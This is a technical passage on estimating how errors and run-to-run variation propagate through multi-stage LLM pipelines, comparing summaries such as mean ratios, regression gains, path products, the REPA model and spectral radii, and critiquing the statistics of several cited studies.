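Two connections count as amplifiers, even though the difference between a typical pair shrinks in both. Depending on the connection, 52 to 65% of the ratios are below 1 and 12 to 23% are above 1.5, with a maximum of about 7. Some of the large ratios come from one-word changes to a query that push documents across the retrieval cut-off. Retrieval barely changes for many queries and changes a lot for a few, so a mean of 1.128 describes neither group.

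Occurrence-lift helps to decide which of the two means to trust. A lift of 0.994 means that retrieval changes in at least 99.4% of pairs with different queries and in at most 0.6% of pairs with the same query. The retrieval stage therefore adds almost no variation of its own, and its ratios reflect the query. The reply writer's output, however, is only 14 percentage points more likely to change when the planner's does, so its mean of 1.069 could easily include a lot of variation unrelated to the planner.

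The second commercial pipeline runs two planners in parallel, followed by a company search, a reranker that reorders the results, and an answer generator. Excluding tool calls that never varied, eight of its nine connections have a mean ratio above 1. The largest is 9.018, from the faster planner to the reranker, and the smallest is 0.341, from the reranker to the generator.

The third is the public question-answering pipeline, with mean ratios from 0.282 to 3.606. Nilayam and Nayak repeated the measurement with a second retrieval program. The strongest amplifiers and absorbers were classified the same way both times, but the mean ratios of three of the ten connections fell on different sides of 1 in the two measurements. The mean ratio from the first retrieval to the second query, for example, was 1.175 with one program and 0.823 with the other.

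### Estimating a gain from repeated runs

The estimates in all three pipelines come from repeated runs on the same input. A team can reproduce the procedure in five steps.

1. Run each task several times and log the output of every stage. Nilayam and Nayak ran 500 tasks three times each in the first and third pipelines.
2. Form all pairs of runs on the same task and compute the distance at each stage. Three runs give three pairs, so 500 tasks give 1,500.
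3. For each connection, separate the pairs whose earlier distance is above the threshold from the rest. The ratio uses only the first group, but the second group shows how much the later stage varies when its input hasn't changed.
4. If the later stage has one input, average the ratios. If it has several, use a regression.
5. Compute an interval by resampling whole tasks.

The fourth step matters because inputs often change together. The planner in the first pipeline reads both the rewritten query and the retrieved documents. Suppose it ignores the query, its output changes by half as much as the documents do, and the documents always change by as much as the query. The ratio for the query is then 0.5, although the planner never uses it. Nilayam and Nayak recommend fitting

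$$d_j = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k + \sum_{k<l} \gamma_{kl}\, d_k d_l + \text{error},$$

where $k$ and $l$ run over the inputs of stage $j$. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ is the gain for one input with the others held constant, and $\gamma_{kl}$ shows whether two changes together have more or less effect than separately. With five inputs, there are 15 coefficients, which they say requires hundreds of pairs.

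The correct $\alpha$ for the query is zero, which is the query's direct effect on the planner's output. Its total effect is 0.5, because a different query changes the documents, which in turn change the output. The regression can separate the two effects only if the query and the documents change by different amounts in some pairs. The equation also has no constant term, so fitting it as written forces the line through the origin, and the stage's own variation then inflates the coefficients. Adding a constant avoids this.

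The fifth step is necessary because pairs share runs. If one of three runs on a task went wrong, two of the three pairs contain it. Drawing 500 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task drawn, and recomputing the gain gives one estimate. The middle 95% of a thousand or more such estimates form the interval.

The number of pairs can greatly overstate the amount of independent data, as it does for the second commercial pipeline. Its 24,693 pairs come from 1,497 runs on 209 different user messages, so each run appears in 33 pairs on average. If the runs had been spread evenly over the messages, there would have been only about 4,600 pairs, so a few frequent messages must supply most of the pairs. If all pairs from the same message gave the same ratio, the correct interval would be about eleven times as wide as one that treats the pairs as independent, even with equal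 numbers of pairs per message. Nilayam and Nayak list the number of pairs for each connection but no intervals. Averaging within each message first would keep the frequent messages from dominating the result.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, apply the same principle to simulations in which language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They count each whole ten-round game as one observation, match the random seeds of the conditions they compare, and resample the matched pairs to get intervals.

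### Why the average ratio misleads

Suppose the distance at the later stage averages 0.3 regardless of what happened before, and the distance at the earlier stage is 0.05 or 0.35 with equal probability. The average ratio is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.3}{0.05} + \frac{0.3}{0.35}\right) \approx 3.4.$$

The stage looks like a strong amplifier, although no error propagates through it. Small denominators produce nearly all of the apparent amplification. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 would discard the pairs with a denominator of 0.05 and lower the gain to 0.86, so the stage would look like an absorber instead.

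Other summaries do better, but none works for every stage. The table compares them on three invented stages with the same earlier distances. Stage A is the one described above. Stage B has an average distance of 0.1 on its own and adds half of the earlier distance. Stage C never varies on its own, but any change in its input moves its output by 0.3.

| Summary | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
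| Mean of the ratios | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Ratio of the means | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Regression slope through the origin | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Regression slope with a constant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ratio of the means, own variation subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The ratio of the means avoids the problem of small denominators but still counts the stage's own variation. A regression with a constant removes that variation too, and gives the correct 0.5 for stage B. It fails on stage C, where any change has an effect but the size of the change makes no difference. A retrieval cut-off can behave somewhat like this, since changing a single word may change which documents come back.

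Stages A and C look identical in the first four rows because those rows use only pairs whose input changed. The stages differ only on pairs whose input stayed the same. The third step of the procedure keeps these pairs so that the last row can use them.

The correction that reduced the second query's gain in the public question-answering pipeline also works for other connections. Nilayam and Nayak give the first two columns below, and the other two follow from their averages and pair counts.

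| Connection | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Ratio of means | Own variation subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query to first retrieval | 1.369 | 0.864 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| First query to second query | 3.230 | 1.182 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| First query to second retrieval | 3.606 | 1.041 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| First retrieval to second query | 0.823 | 0.716 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| First retrieval to second retrieval | 0.928 | 0.886 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
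| Second retrieval to answer | 0.282 | 0.146 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The largest gain almost disappears after correction, because the second retrieval differs by an average of 0.341 between runs with the same first query and about 0.345 between runs with different ones. Only 156 pairs had the same first query, so sampling error could move the corrected gain by a few tenths, but not to 3.6. Only the first retrieval still has a gain above 1, because it never varies when its query stays the same. Using the median does not solve the problem, since it stays above 1 for both connections that consist mostly of noise.

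These corrections are rough. If the runs with an unchanged first query come mainly from easy questions, the subtraction removes too little, and the true gains are even smaller.

The mean ratio of 9.018 in the second commercial pipeline has the same weakness. The average distances are 0.180 at the faster planner and 0.538 at the reranker, a ratio of 3.0. If the reranker's distance can't exceed 1, a mean ratio of 9 requires the average of $1/d_i$ to be at least 9, so many of the planner's distances must be small. From the company search to the generator, the mean ratio is 1.505, but the average distances are 0.281 and 0.178, a ratio of 0.63. (These averages cover all pairs, including those below the threshold.) Working out how much of the 3.0 comes from the reranker's own variation would require its average distance when its input stays the same.

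Two summaries of the same data can differ greatly. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) makes small changes to a model's next-token probabilities and measures how much the value of the continuation changes. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of about 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios is about 1.5, nearly 40 times as large. The slope is useful for describing the overall trend, and the percentile for assessing rare large jumps.

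An intervention allows a cleaner correction than logs do. The experimenter sets the earlier output to $x$ and then to $x'$, re-runs the later stage many times with each, and computes the energy distance $\mathcal{E}_j$ between the two sets of outputs. The two fixed inputs have an energy distance of $2\,d_i(x, x')$, so the gain is

$$G(x, x') = \frac{\mathcal{E}_j}{2\, d_i(x, x')}.$$

For the writer, the square root of this gain matched the Wasserstein gain of 0.6. The square root suits a stage where the corruption changes how often each output occurs, but not one where it shifts every output, such as the analyst, whose gain of 11 under relative error would become 3.3. Taking the root never moves a gain across 1, but it can change the size a lot, so the experimenter should decide whether to use it before seeing the results.

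When the outputs are numbers, the Wasserstein distance avoids this choice. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, the experimenter sorts both sets of outputs, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and averages the absolute differences. Random variation makes this average positive even without an effect. Comparing two sets of runs that both use $x$ shows the size of that bias.

### When the label depends on the units

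Even after noise is subtracted, whether a stage's gain is above 1 depends on the scale of the distances measured at each stage. Suppose a corruption has a size of 0.10 in the note, 0.20 in the analyst's text and 0.10 in the report. The analyst then has a gain of 2 and the writer a gain of 0.5. If every distance at the analyst's stage were divided by 4, for example because a new embedding model places texts closer together, the corruption would have a size of 0.05 there. The analyst's gain would become 0.5 and the writer's 2, although neither stage behaves differently. The product of the two gains is 1 in both cases, because the analyst's distance is the numerator of the analyst's gain and the denominator of the writer's.

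Nilayam and Nayak warn that labels are unreliable for gains near 1, but labels for large gains can be unreliable too, because a gain depends on how each stage's distance is scaled. If they divided the reranker's distance and its threshold by 10, the gain into the reranker would fall from 9.018 to 0.90 and the gain out of it would rise from 0.341 to 3.41, while the product would remain 3.08. They flagged the reranker as a noisy stage between strong amplifiers and an absorber. That description depends entirely on how the reranker's distance is scaled relative to those of its neighbours, so removing the reranker was the better test.

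Combining several kinds of error into one number raises the same problem. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from manufacturing that tracks how variation passes from one production stage to the next. It describes a run by several numbers and replaces the single gain with a matrix. In the paper's illustration, one unit of retrieval error becomes 0.9 units of retrieval error, 0.3 of reasoning error and 0.2 of verification error after the next stage. Adding these gives a gain of 1.4, while taking the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) gives 0.97. Unlike either total, the matrix shows how much of each kind of error results.

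Zhang and colleagues estimate such matrices from existing logs of fault-free runs by regressing each stage's numbers on those of the stage before. The matrix therefore describes how ordinary variation spreads, but real errors may be larger or of a different kind. If an agent corrects obvious mistakes but accepts small differences in wording, the matrix would overstate how much mistakes propagate.

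One way to make a gain comparable with 1 is to measure the same quantity at both points. Ye and colleagues use the term amplification only when the two effects they compare are on a common scale. They described the same persona to a model either plainly or in more descriptive language and measured how often the model cooperated. For GPT-5.2, the wording changed the cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 percentage points against four opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75.2 points when two copies of the model played each other. The difference is 48.1 points (95% interval 32.7 to 62.2). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed amplification, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 the effect was 8.8 points smaller between copies than against the fixed opponents.

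This comparison is between two kinds of game, whereas a stage gain compares two points in the same run. The principle still applies to a pipeline if the same field appears at both stages. The writer's growth figure and the analyst's are both in percentage points, so a gain of 0.6 between them has a clear meaning. Revenue and growth have no common unit. In a second experiment, on a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues measured whom the agents replied to and then the structure of the resulting network. They report the two effects separately, without computing a gain.

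Dividing each distance by the stage's noise floor expresses a change as a multiple of ordinary variation. This can work for injected corruptions, unless the stage's noise floor is zero, as it is for the first retrieval with its query held fixed. It doesn't work for logged pairs, because the noise floor is the average of the same distances. After the division, every stage has an average distance of 1, so every ratio of means is also 1.

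A scale based on probability works for any kind of output. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) scores an observation by $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that an ordinary run produces something at least as extreme. It shows that when an unusual value passes through a normally working mechanism, the resulting score is usually at most about the original score multiplied by a contraction coefficient. For two linearly related quantities with Gaussian noise, that coefficient is the square of their correlation. With a correlation of 0.7, a one-in-a-thousand event ($S = 6.9$) would lead to a score of at most about 3.4, or roughly one in thirty.

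Orchard and colleagues also show that this score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the data-processing inequality applies again. Every stage can be measured on a common probability scale, but an error will rarely appear to grow on it. In the financial example, a change in revenue from 110 to 120 changes growth from 10% to 20%, and the two changes are equally rare if last year's revenue is fixed. The error grows only relative to what the report's reader considers a large difference.

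Comparing two versions of the same connection doesn't require a common scale for the two stages' distances. In the public pipeline, replacing one retriever with the other raised the mean ratio from the first query to the first retrieval from 1.049 to 1.369 (a 31% increase), and the median from 0.258 to 0.864 (235%). Multiplying either stage's distance by a constant would change all four ratios but not the percentage increases, provided the threshold was scaled with it.

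## Combining stage gains along the pipeline

If the analyst's stage doubles a change in the note and the writer's stage halves a change in the analyst's text, the path product is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This suggests that a change in the note reaches the report at its original size. An experimenter who compares only the note and the report may measure a different gain, depending on what kind of gains were multiplied.

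### Worst-case gains

Worst-case gains always multiply to an upper bound. If the first stage enlarges any change by a factor of at most $L(K_1)$ and the second by at most $L(K_2)$, the two together satisfy

$$L(K_1 K_2) \le L(K_1)\,L(K_2),$$

provided that both factors use the same distance for the text between the stages. The same inequality holds for contraction coefficients. In the two-state model it is an equality, which is why the effect of one initial error after $n$ stages was exactly $(s-a)^n$.

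The bound can be far too high, because the worst inputs for two stages may not occur together. The analyst's gain is 101 when growth changes from 0.5% to 1%. If the writer calls any growth below 2% "flat", that change disappears from the report. The writer's worst case is a change from just below 2% to just above it, where the analyst's gain is only about 50.

In a pipeline with branches, a change can reach the end by several routes. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the end-to-end contraction coefficient for this case, again for total variation distance. It is at most the probability that an unbroken route would remain from the source to the end if each stage were kept with a probability equal to its own coefficient and deleted otherwise.

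Suppose two analysts read the same note and a writer reads both of their texts. Each analyst has a coefficient of 0.6 and the writer has 0.9. If each stage is kept independently with probability equal to its coefficient, at least one analyst remains with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, so the bound on the pipeline's coefficient is 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756. Adding the products of the coefficients along the two paths also gives a valid bound, but it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08, which is useless because the coefficient can never exceed 1. Both bounds assume that the graph shows every influence on a stage, so an unrecorded cause shared by the two analysts would invalidate them.

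### Average ratios

Let $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ be the distances between two runs at three successive stages. For any pair of runs in which $d_A$ and $d_B$ are not zero,

$$\frac{d_C}{d_A} = \frac{d_B}{d_A} \cdot \frac{d_C}{d_B}.$$

This is plain arithmetic. But the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance:

$$E\!\left[\frac{d_C}{d_A}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{d_B}{d_A}\right] E\!\left[\frac{d_C}{d_B}\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{d_B}{d_A}, \frac{d_C}{d_B}\right).$$

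Mean ratios multiply exactly only if successive ratios are uncorrelated. They are often correlated, because $d_B$ is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next. A large $d_B$ raises the first ratio and lowers the second, which makes their covariance negative and the path product too high. Suppose the three distances vary independently, so that no error propagates, and $d_B$ is 0.05 or 0.35 with equal probability. The path product then exceeds the true mean ratio by a factor of $E[d_B]\,E[1/d_B] = 0.2 \times 11.4 \approx 2.3$.

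The arithmetic also requires that both ratios come from the same pairs of runs. A team that tests each stage in a separate experiment must also assume that each gain holds at every size of change. Suppose any change in the query changes a retrieval stage's documents by 0.3. When tested with query changes of 0.6, the stage has a gain of 0.5. In the pipeline, however, an earlier stage shrinks a change of 0.6 to 0.1 before it reaches the query. The path product is then $\tfrac16 \times 0.5 = 0.083$, which predicts a change of 0.05 in the documents, but the actual change is 0.3.

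We can test path products using the mean ratios that Nilayam and Nayak published for their second commercial pipeline and the public question-answering pipeline. For each route, the table compares the path product with the mean ratio they measured directly between its two ends.

| Pipeline | Route | Path product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Faster planner → company search → reranker | 14.9 | 9.02 |
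| Commercial | Slower planner → company search → reranker | 14.0 | 5.98 |
| Commercial | Faster planner → reranker → generator | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Commercial | Company search → reranker → generator | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| Public | First query → first retrieval → second query | 1.13 | 3.23 |
| Public | First query → second query → second retrieval | 3.39 | 3.61 |
| Public | First query → second query → answer | 2.25 | 1.19 |
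| Public | All five stages in order | 0.33 | 1.19 |

Three of the eight products come within 10% of the measured value. The others miss by factors of 1.6 to 3.6, in both directions.

Negative covariance probably explains much of the excess. The low products occur because the second query could vary even when the first retrieval did not change, and the first retrieval stayed the same in 536 of the 1,344 pairs with different first queries. Variation in the second query in those pairs counts towards the measured ratio between the two queries, but the ratio from the first retrieval to the second query excludes them because its denominator would be zero.

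For the whole chain, the path product indicates attenuation, but the direct measurement indicates amplification. Subtracting each stage's own variation, as for single stages, lowers the product to below 0.03 and the direct gain to about 0.18. Both then indicate that the chain attenuates changes. The remaining gap could be sampling error, because few pairs had an unchanged first query.

### What a matching path product shows

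Nilayam and Nayak tested path products on two pairs of stages in their first commercial pipeline and found that they agreed with the measured ratios to within about 4%. The only route from the message classifier to the reply writer goes through the planner and has a product of 0.857 × 1.069 = 0.916, compared with a measured ratio of 0.879. Their list of connections contains three routes from the query rewriter to the reply writer, and the measured ratio for that pair is 0.366.

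| Route from the query rewriter to the reply writer | Path product |
|---|---|
| Through document retrieval | 1.128 × 0.313 = 0.353 |
| Through the planner | 0.297 × 1.069 = 0.317 |
| Through document retrieval, then the planner | 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 = 0.356 |

The published comparison uses 0.356, the largest of the three products. If each product were the share of the change that travels along its route, the total gain would be their sum. The two shorter routes would give 0.67, and all three would give 1.03, nearly three times the measured value.

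Yet the product along each route alone is fairly close to 0.366, because the equation for $d_C/d_A$ holds for any stage $B$ whose output differs between the runs, whether or not $B$ passes anything on. Each product therefore estimates the whole gain, and adding the products counts the same change three times. The agreement suggests that successive ratios were almost uncorrelated in this pipeline, but it does not show which route the change took.

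Nilayam and Nayak conclude from the agreement that interactions between branches are negligible, but they acknowledge in their appendix that the check covers multiplication along a sequence, not branches that rejoin. Two pairs of stages without intervals are also weak evidence for a general rule, particularly since one pair includes the connection from the classifier to the planner, which has an occurrence-lift of only 0.041.

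### Adding routes without double counting

To add routes correctly, an experimenter needs the effect of each input with the others held constant. Yu and colleagues estimate such effects in a model they call Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). They describe the difference between the reference and perturbed runs at any point by four numbers from 0 to 1, one each for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Every model call has two matrices:

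$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v + \varepsilon_v^{\text{in}}, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}} + \varepsilon_v^{\text{out}}.$$

The vector $f_v$ lists the differences in the source and in the outputs of earlier calls that feed call $v$. The assembly matrix $A_v$ describes how those differences combine in the call's input. The response matrix $M_v$ describes how the model turns a difference in its input into a difference in its output. It can link one type of error in the input to another type in the output. For example, an entry of 0.3 in the hallucination row and the factual-error column means that a factual difference of 0.1 in the input adds 0.03 to the predicted hallucination difference in the output. The terms $\varepsilon$ are the parts of the differences that the matrices don't account for.

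Yu and colleagues fit both matrices by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, and allow no negative entries. They then combine all calls into one formula. Let $z$ be the difference at the source and $\hat y$ the predicted difference in the final output:

$$\hat y = G z, \qquad G = C \left(\sum_{k=0}^{L} W^k\right) M B.$$

From right to left, $B$ puts the source's difference into the inputs of the calls that receive it, and $M$ turns input differences into output differences. The matrix $W$ carries a difference from one call's output to the output of the next, so its entry for the connection from $u$ to $v$ is $M_v$ times the part of $A_v$ that applies to $u$. The power $W^k$ covers every route with $k$ connections, and $L$ is the number of connections in the longest route. $C$ picks out the last call's output. Feedback rounds appear as repeated copies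 of the same call, which keeps the sum finite.

A version with one type of error shows how the formula adds a branch that rejoins the pipeline. The writer reads both the note and the analyst's text. The coefficients below are invented.

- The extractor's response is 0.9.
- The analyst's input changes by as much as the note does, and the analyst's response is 1.5.
- The writer's input changes by 0.3 times the change in the note plus 0.5 times the change in the analyst's text, and the writer's response is 0.8.

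With the calls in the order extractor, analyst, writer,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.24 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^3 = 0.$$

The direct route from the note to the report contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the route through the analyst contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Multiplying their sum, 0.84, by the extractor's 0.9 gives $G = 0.756$, so a change of 0.2 in the filing changes the report by about 0.15.

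Suppose someone computes separate ratios from the same runs, in which the note changes by 0.18, the analyst's text by 0.27 and the report by 0.151. The ratio from the note to the report is 0.84. The ratios from the note to the analyst and from the analyst to the report are 1.5 and 0.56, and their product is also 0.84. Adding this product to the note-to-report ratio would give 1.68, twice the true gain, through the same double counting as in the sum of 1.03 for the query rewriter.

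Regression can separate the effects of the writer's two inputs only if the inputs do not always change in the same proportion. Yu and colleagues fit each matrix to runs with the error in different places, which helps to vary that proportion. However, their regressions, like the one Nilayam and Nayak recommend, have no constant term, so a call's own variation inflates the coefficients. Yu and colleagues ran these experiments at temperature zero, which should reduce that variation but may not remove it.

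Unexplained differences propagate too. If the analyst's text differs by 0.05 more than the fitted response implies, the prediction for the report is off by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. An unexplained 0.05 in the extractor's note would cause a larger error, 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.042, because the note affects the report by both routes.

### How well the composed model predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions they had not used for fitting, giving it only the measured difference at the source and the structure of the workflow. They compared it with three regressions that map the source directly to the final output. The most flexible, the direct fit in the table, uses a full four-by-four matrix.

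| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, REPA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation, direct fit | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Mean absolute error, REPA | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Mean absolute error, direct fit | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted gains put the experimental conditions in the same order as the observed gains do. REPA is much better at ordering the conditions, but its absolute error is only 0.02 to 0.03 lower. An error of 0.22 is also large on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the worked example it would exceed the predicted change of 0.15.

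Part of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from information that the direct fit lacks. REPA accounts for where the error entered and has separate coefficients for shared and local exposure. The direct fit uses one matrix for all placements within a workflow, so it predicts the same outcome for a given source difference whether one agent or every agent saw the error. Comparing REPA with a separate direct fit for each placement would have been a fairer test of whether composing local responses helps.

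A wider benchmark of ten subject areas also shows the gap between ranking and size, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 and an average absolute error of 0.29. For questions about DNA, the correlation is 0.93 and the error is 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation is still 0.82, but the error is 0.39. REPA's results therefore support using it to decide which conditions to worry about most, but give much less reason to trust the size of the gains it predicts.

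A language model acting as a judge made the measurements. In the audit of severity grades, two differently worded prompts agreed almost perfectly on changes in factual errors within each reference model (0.99) and slightly less on hallucination (0.89). Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their main judge based on its agreement with the reference models and its price. The audit did not cover the distances used for the prediction results. One prompt scored the differences in both a call's input and its output, so a bias that inflates both scores would make them look more closely linked.

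They recommend 100 measurements per agent. To choose that number, they repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 records and recorded how much the average gain varied. The range of averages was 0.19 to 0.24 times as wide with 100 records as with 5, and 0.16 to 0.19 times as wide with 150. But the range of almost any average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which alone predicts ratios of $\sqrt{5/100} = 0.22$ and $\sqrt{5/150} = 0.18$.

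The result therefore does not show whether 100 measurements are enough for a particular purpose, which depends on the interval's absolute width. The test also measured distance by the overlap between sentences, not by the four scores that REPA predicts. A team should compute the interval for its own gains and keep measuring until it is narrow enough for the decision they need to make.

### Loops and the spectral radius

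Some papers judge whether errors grow by the spectral radius of a matrix of gains, written $\rho$. This is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Gelfand's formula shows what it measures:

$$\rho(F) = \lim_{k \to \infty} \lVert F^k \rVert^{1/k}.$$

The spectral radius is the growth per application when the same matrix acts again and again.

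A pipeline without feedback has no such repetition. Every route through it ends after finitely many steps, so its spectral radius $\rho(W)$ is zero however large the gains are. In the worked example, $W^3 = 0$, so $\rho(W) = 0$ even though the analyst's stage amplifies changes by 1.5.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) multiplies the matrices of all $T$ steps in a run into one matrix, $F_T$, and applies Gelfand's formula to it. The resulting spectral radius describes what would happen if the whole sequence of steps repeated indefinitely. For a single run, the relevant quantity is the norm $\lVert F_T \rVert$, the largest factor by which one pass can enlarge a change. This norm can be large even when the spectral radius is small.

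In a real loop, the spectral radius is informative. Suppose a writer and a reviewer pass a draft back and forth. The reviewer's comments change by twice as much as the draft, and the next draft changes by 0.4 times as much as the comments. One full round multiplies a change by 0.8, so after five rounds about a third of it remains. If the writer's gain were 0.6 instead, a round would multiply the change by 1.2, and after five rounds it would be 2.5 times its original size. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a model of this kind for many agents:

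$$H^{(t+1)} = P\,H^{(t)} + \varepsilon^{(t)},$$

where $H^{(t)}$ lists the agents' hallucination levels in round $t$. Amplification corresponds to $\rho(P) > 1$. Even in a loop that settles down, an early change can be large. In the writer's and reviewer's first round, the comments change by twice as much as the draft in both cases, which matters if the process stops there.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads among agents that exchange messages over several rounds. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. Then

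$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1 - s_i(t)\big)\Big[1 - \prod_{j} \big(1 - \beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, where $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one other agent passes the claim on. Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim persuades its reader. The formula treats the senders' attempts as independent.

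While few agents hold the claim, the equation is approximately linear:

$$s(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)\,I + \beta A\big]\, s(t),$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the $a_{ij}$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue is $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$, so the claim spreads at first if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword among five agents and counted how many repeated it over five rounds. The spectral radii in the table follow from their definitions of the three structures.

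| Structure | $\rho(A)$ | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, messages in both directions | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |

For the one-way chain, the spectral condition is 0 > 0.005, which is false, yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. The equation is still consistent with this result, because agents rarely drop the codeword and each one passes it to the next with high probability, so the number of agents with it rises until the chain ends. The condition describes growth that could continue indefinitely in the linear model, which a chain of five agents cannot produce.

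The fitted numbers are also less certain than they look in the table, because the model fits two parameters to an average curve with four points. The codeword carries no meaning, so $\beta$ measures how readily agents copy text and may differ for a claim they could check.

Published spectral radii also depend on a convention. If the matrix has a 1 on the diagonal for each agent, meaning that agents keep their own state from round to round, a one-way chain has a spectral radius of 1 instead of 0. *Contagion Networks* (2026) uses such a diagonal and therefore treats only the excess over 1 as the effect of feedback between agents. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a chain also has a spectral radius of 1. The chain had a smaller spectral radius than a star or a mesh, but roughly twice their cumulative error. The paper attributes the larger error to random deviations that every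 agent adds, which the spectral radius does not include.

### When a small change switches the route

Path products and REPA both assume that a change grows or shrinks in proportion to its size. Many pipelines violate this assumption because some outputs determine which stage runs next. In the cascade that Nilayam and Nayak traced from the query rewriter, a planner change of about 0.01 made the run take a different path. Multiplying that change by the planner's gain of 1.069 would predict a change of 0.011 in the reply, but this assumes that the same stages ran in both cases.

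The size of a change is a poor predictor of whether the pipeline will switch paths. When Nilayam and Nayak changed the rewritten query, the path differed in 37.5% of pairs, and when they changed how an earlier stage classified the user's message, it differed in 36.5%. Among the runs that switched after a new classification, the planner's output had changed by about 0.27, 27 times as much as in the query experiment, and the reply had changed by about 0.53.

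The figure of 0.01 is a little puzzling because the worked example gives the planner five fields, so with equal weights a single flipped category would produce a distance of 0.2. The average may include many pairs in which the planner's category did not flip, or the real record may have many more fields. Either way, a team cannot determine a safe limit from an overall distance.

Suppose the reply changes by $g$ times the change $d$ in the query as long as the route stays the same, and by a fixed amount $J$ if the route switches, which happens with probability $p(d)$. The expected change in the reply is

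$$\big(1 - p(d)\big)\, g\, d + p(d)\, J.$$

In an example with $g = 0.4$ and $J = 0.8$, the route switches in 37.5% of runs when $d$ is above 0.25 and in none when $d$ is below it. An input change of 0.1 then produces an output change of 0.04, a gain of 0.4. An input change of 0.7 produces an average output change of 0.625 × 0.28 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.475, a gain of 0.68. Extrapolating from small changes would give only 0.28. No constant gain describes this connection.

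A switch can also add or remove stages. In the same pipeline, telling the planner that a web search was certainly needed changed the path in 75.9% of pairs by inserting a search stage. Overriding the check on whether the available context was sufficient changed the path in 63.4% of the pairs where the override had an effect, because the pipeline then skipped document retrieval. If retrieval ran in only one of the two runs, the distance between them at that stage is undefined, and a path product through it has a missing factor. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the workflow in advance and leave workflows that change during a run to future work.

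Proportionality can fail even on a fixed route, where branches rejoin. In a majority vote among three analysts, one wrong answer doesn't change the result, but two identical wrong answers do. A linear model that gives each analyst a weight of one third predicts changes of 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0 and 1. The deviation is smaller when the writer reads both the note and the analyst's growth figure. The separate effects of the two errors added up to 0.86, while their combined effect was 0.96.

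A team can limit these problems by computing gains only from pairs of runs that took the same route, and reporting separately how often corruptions of different sizes change the route. It should also measure the gain directly from the first stage to the last for a few corruptions. If the composed gain differs from the direct measurement by more than sampling error, the team should use the direct measurement.

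## Bounding total error as the number of stages grows

The gains so far measure the effect of a single corruption at one known stage. In normal operation every stage can add a new error, so a team that extends its pipeline from three stages to twenty needs to know how large the combined error can become.

### Adding up the stage errors

Compare the pipeline with a reference pipeline that starts from the same filing and makes no fresh errors. Write $K_k^*$ for the reference kernels, $P_k^*$ for the distribution of the reference state after stage $k$, and $P_k$ for the distribution in the real pipeline. The error of stage $k$ is the average total variation distance between what the real stage and the reference stage do with the same correct input:

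$$\varepsilon_k = E_{u \sim P_{k-1}^*}\, D_{TV}\big(K_k(\cdot \mid u),\, K_k^*(\cdot \mid u)\big).$$

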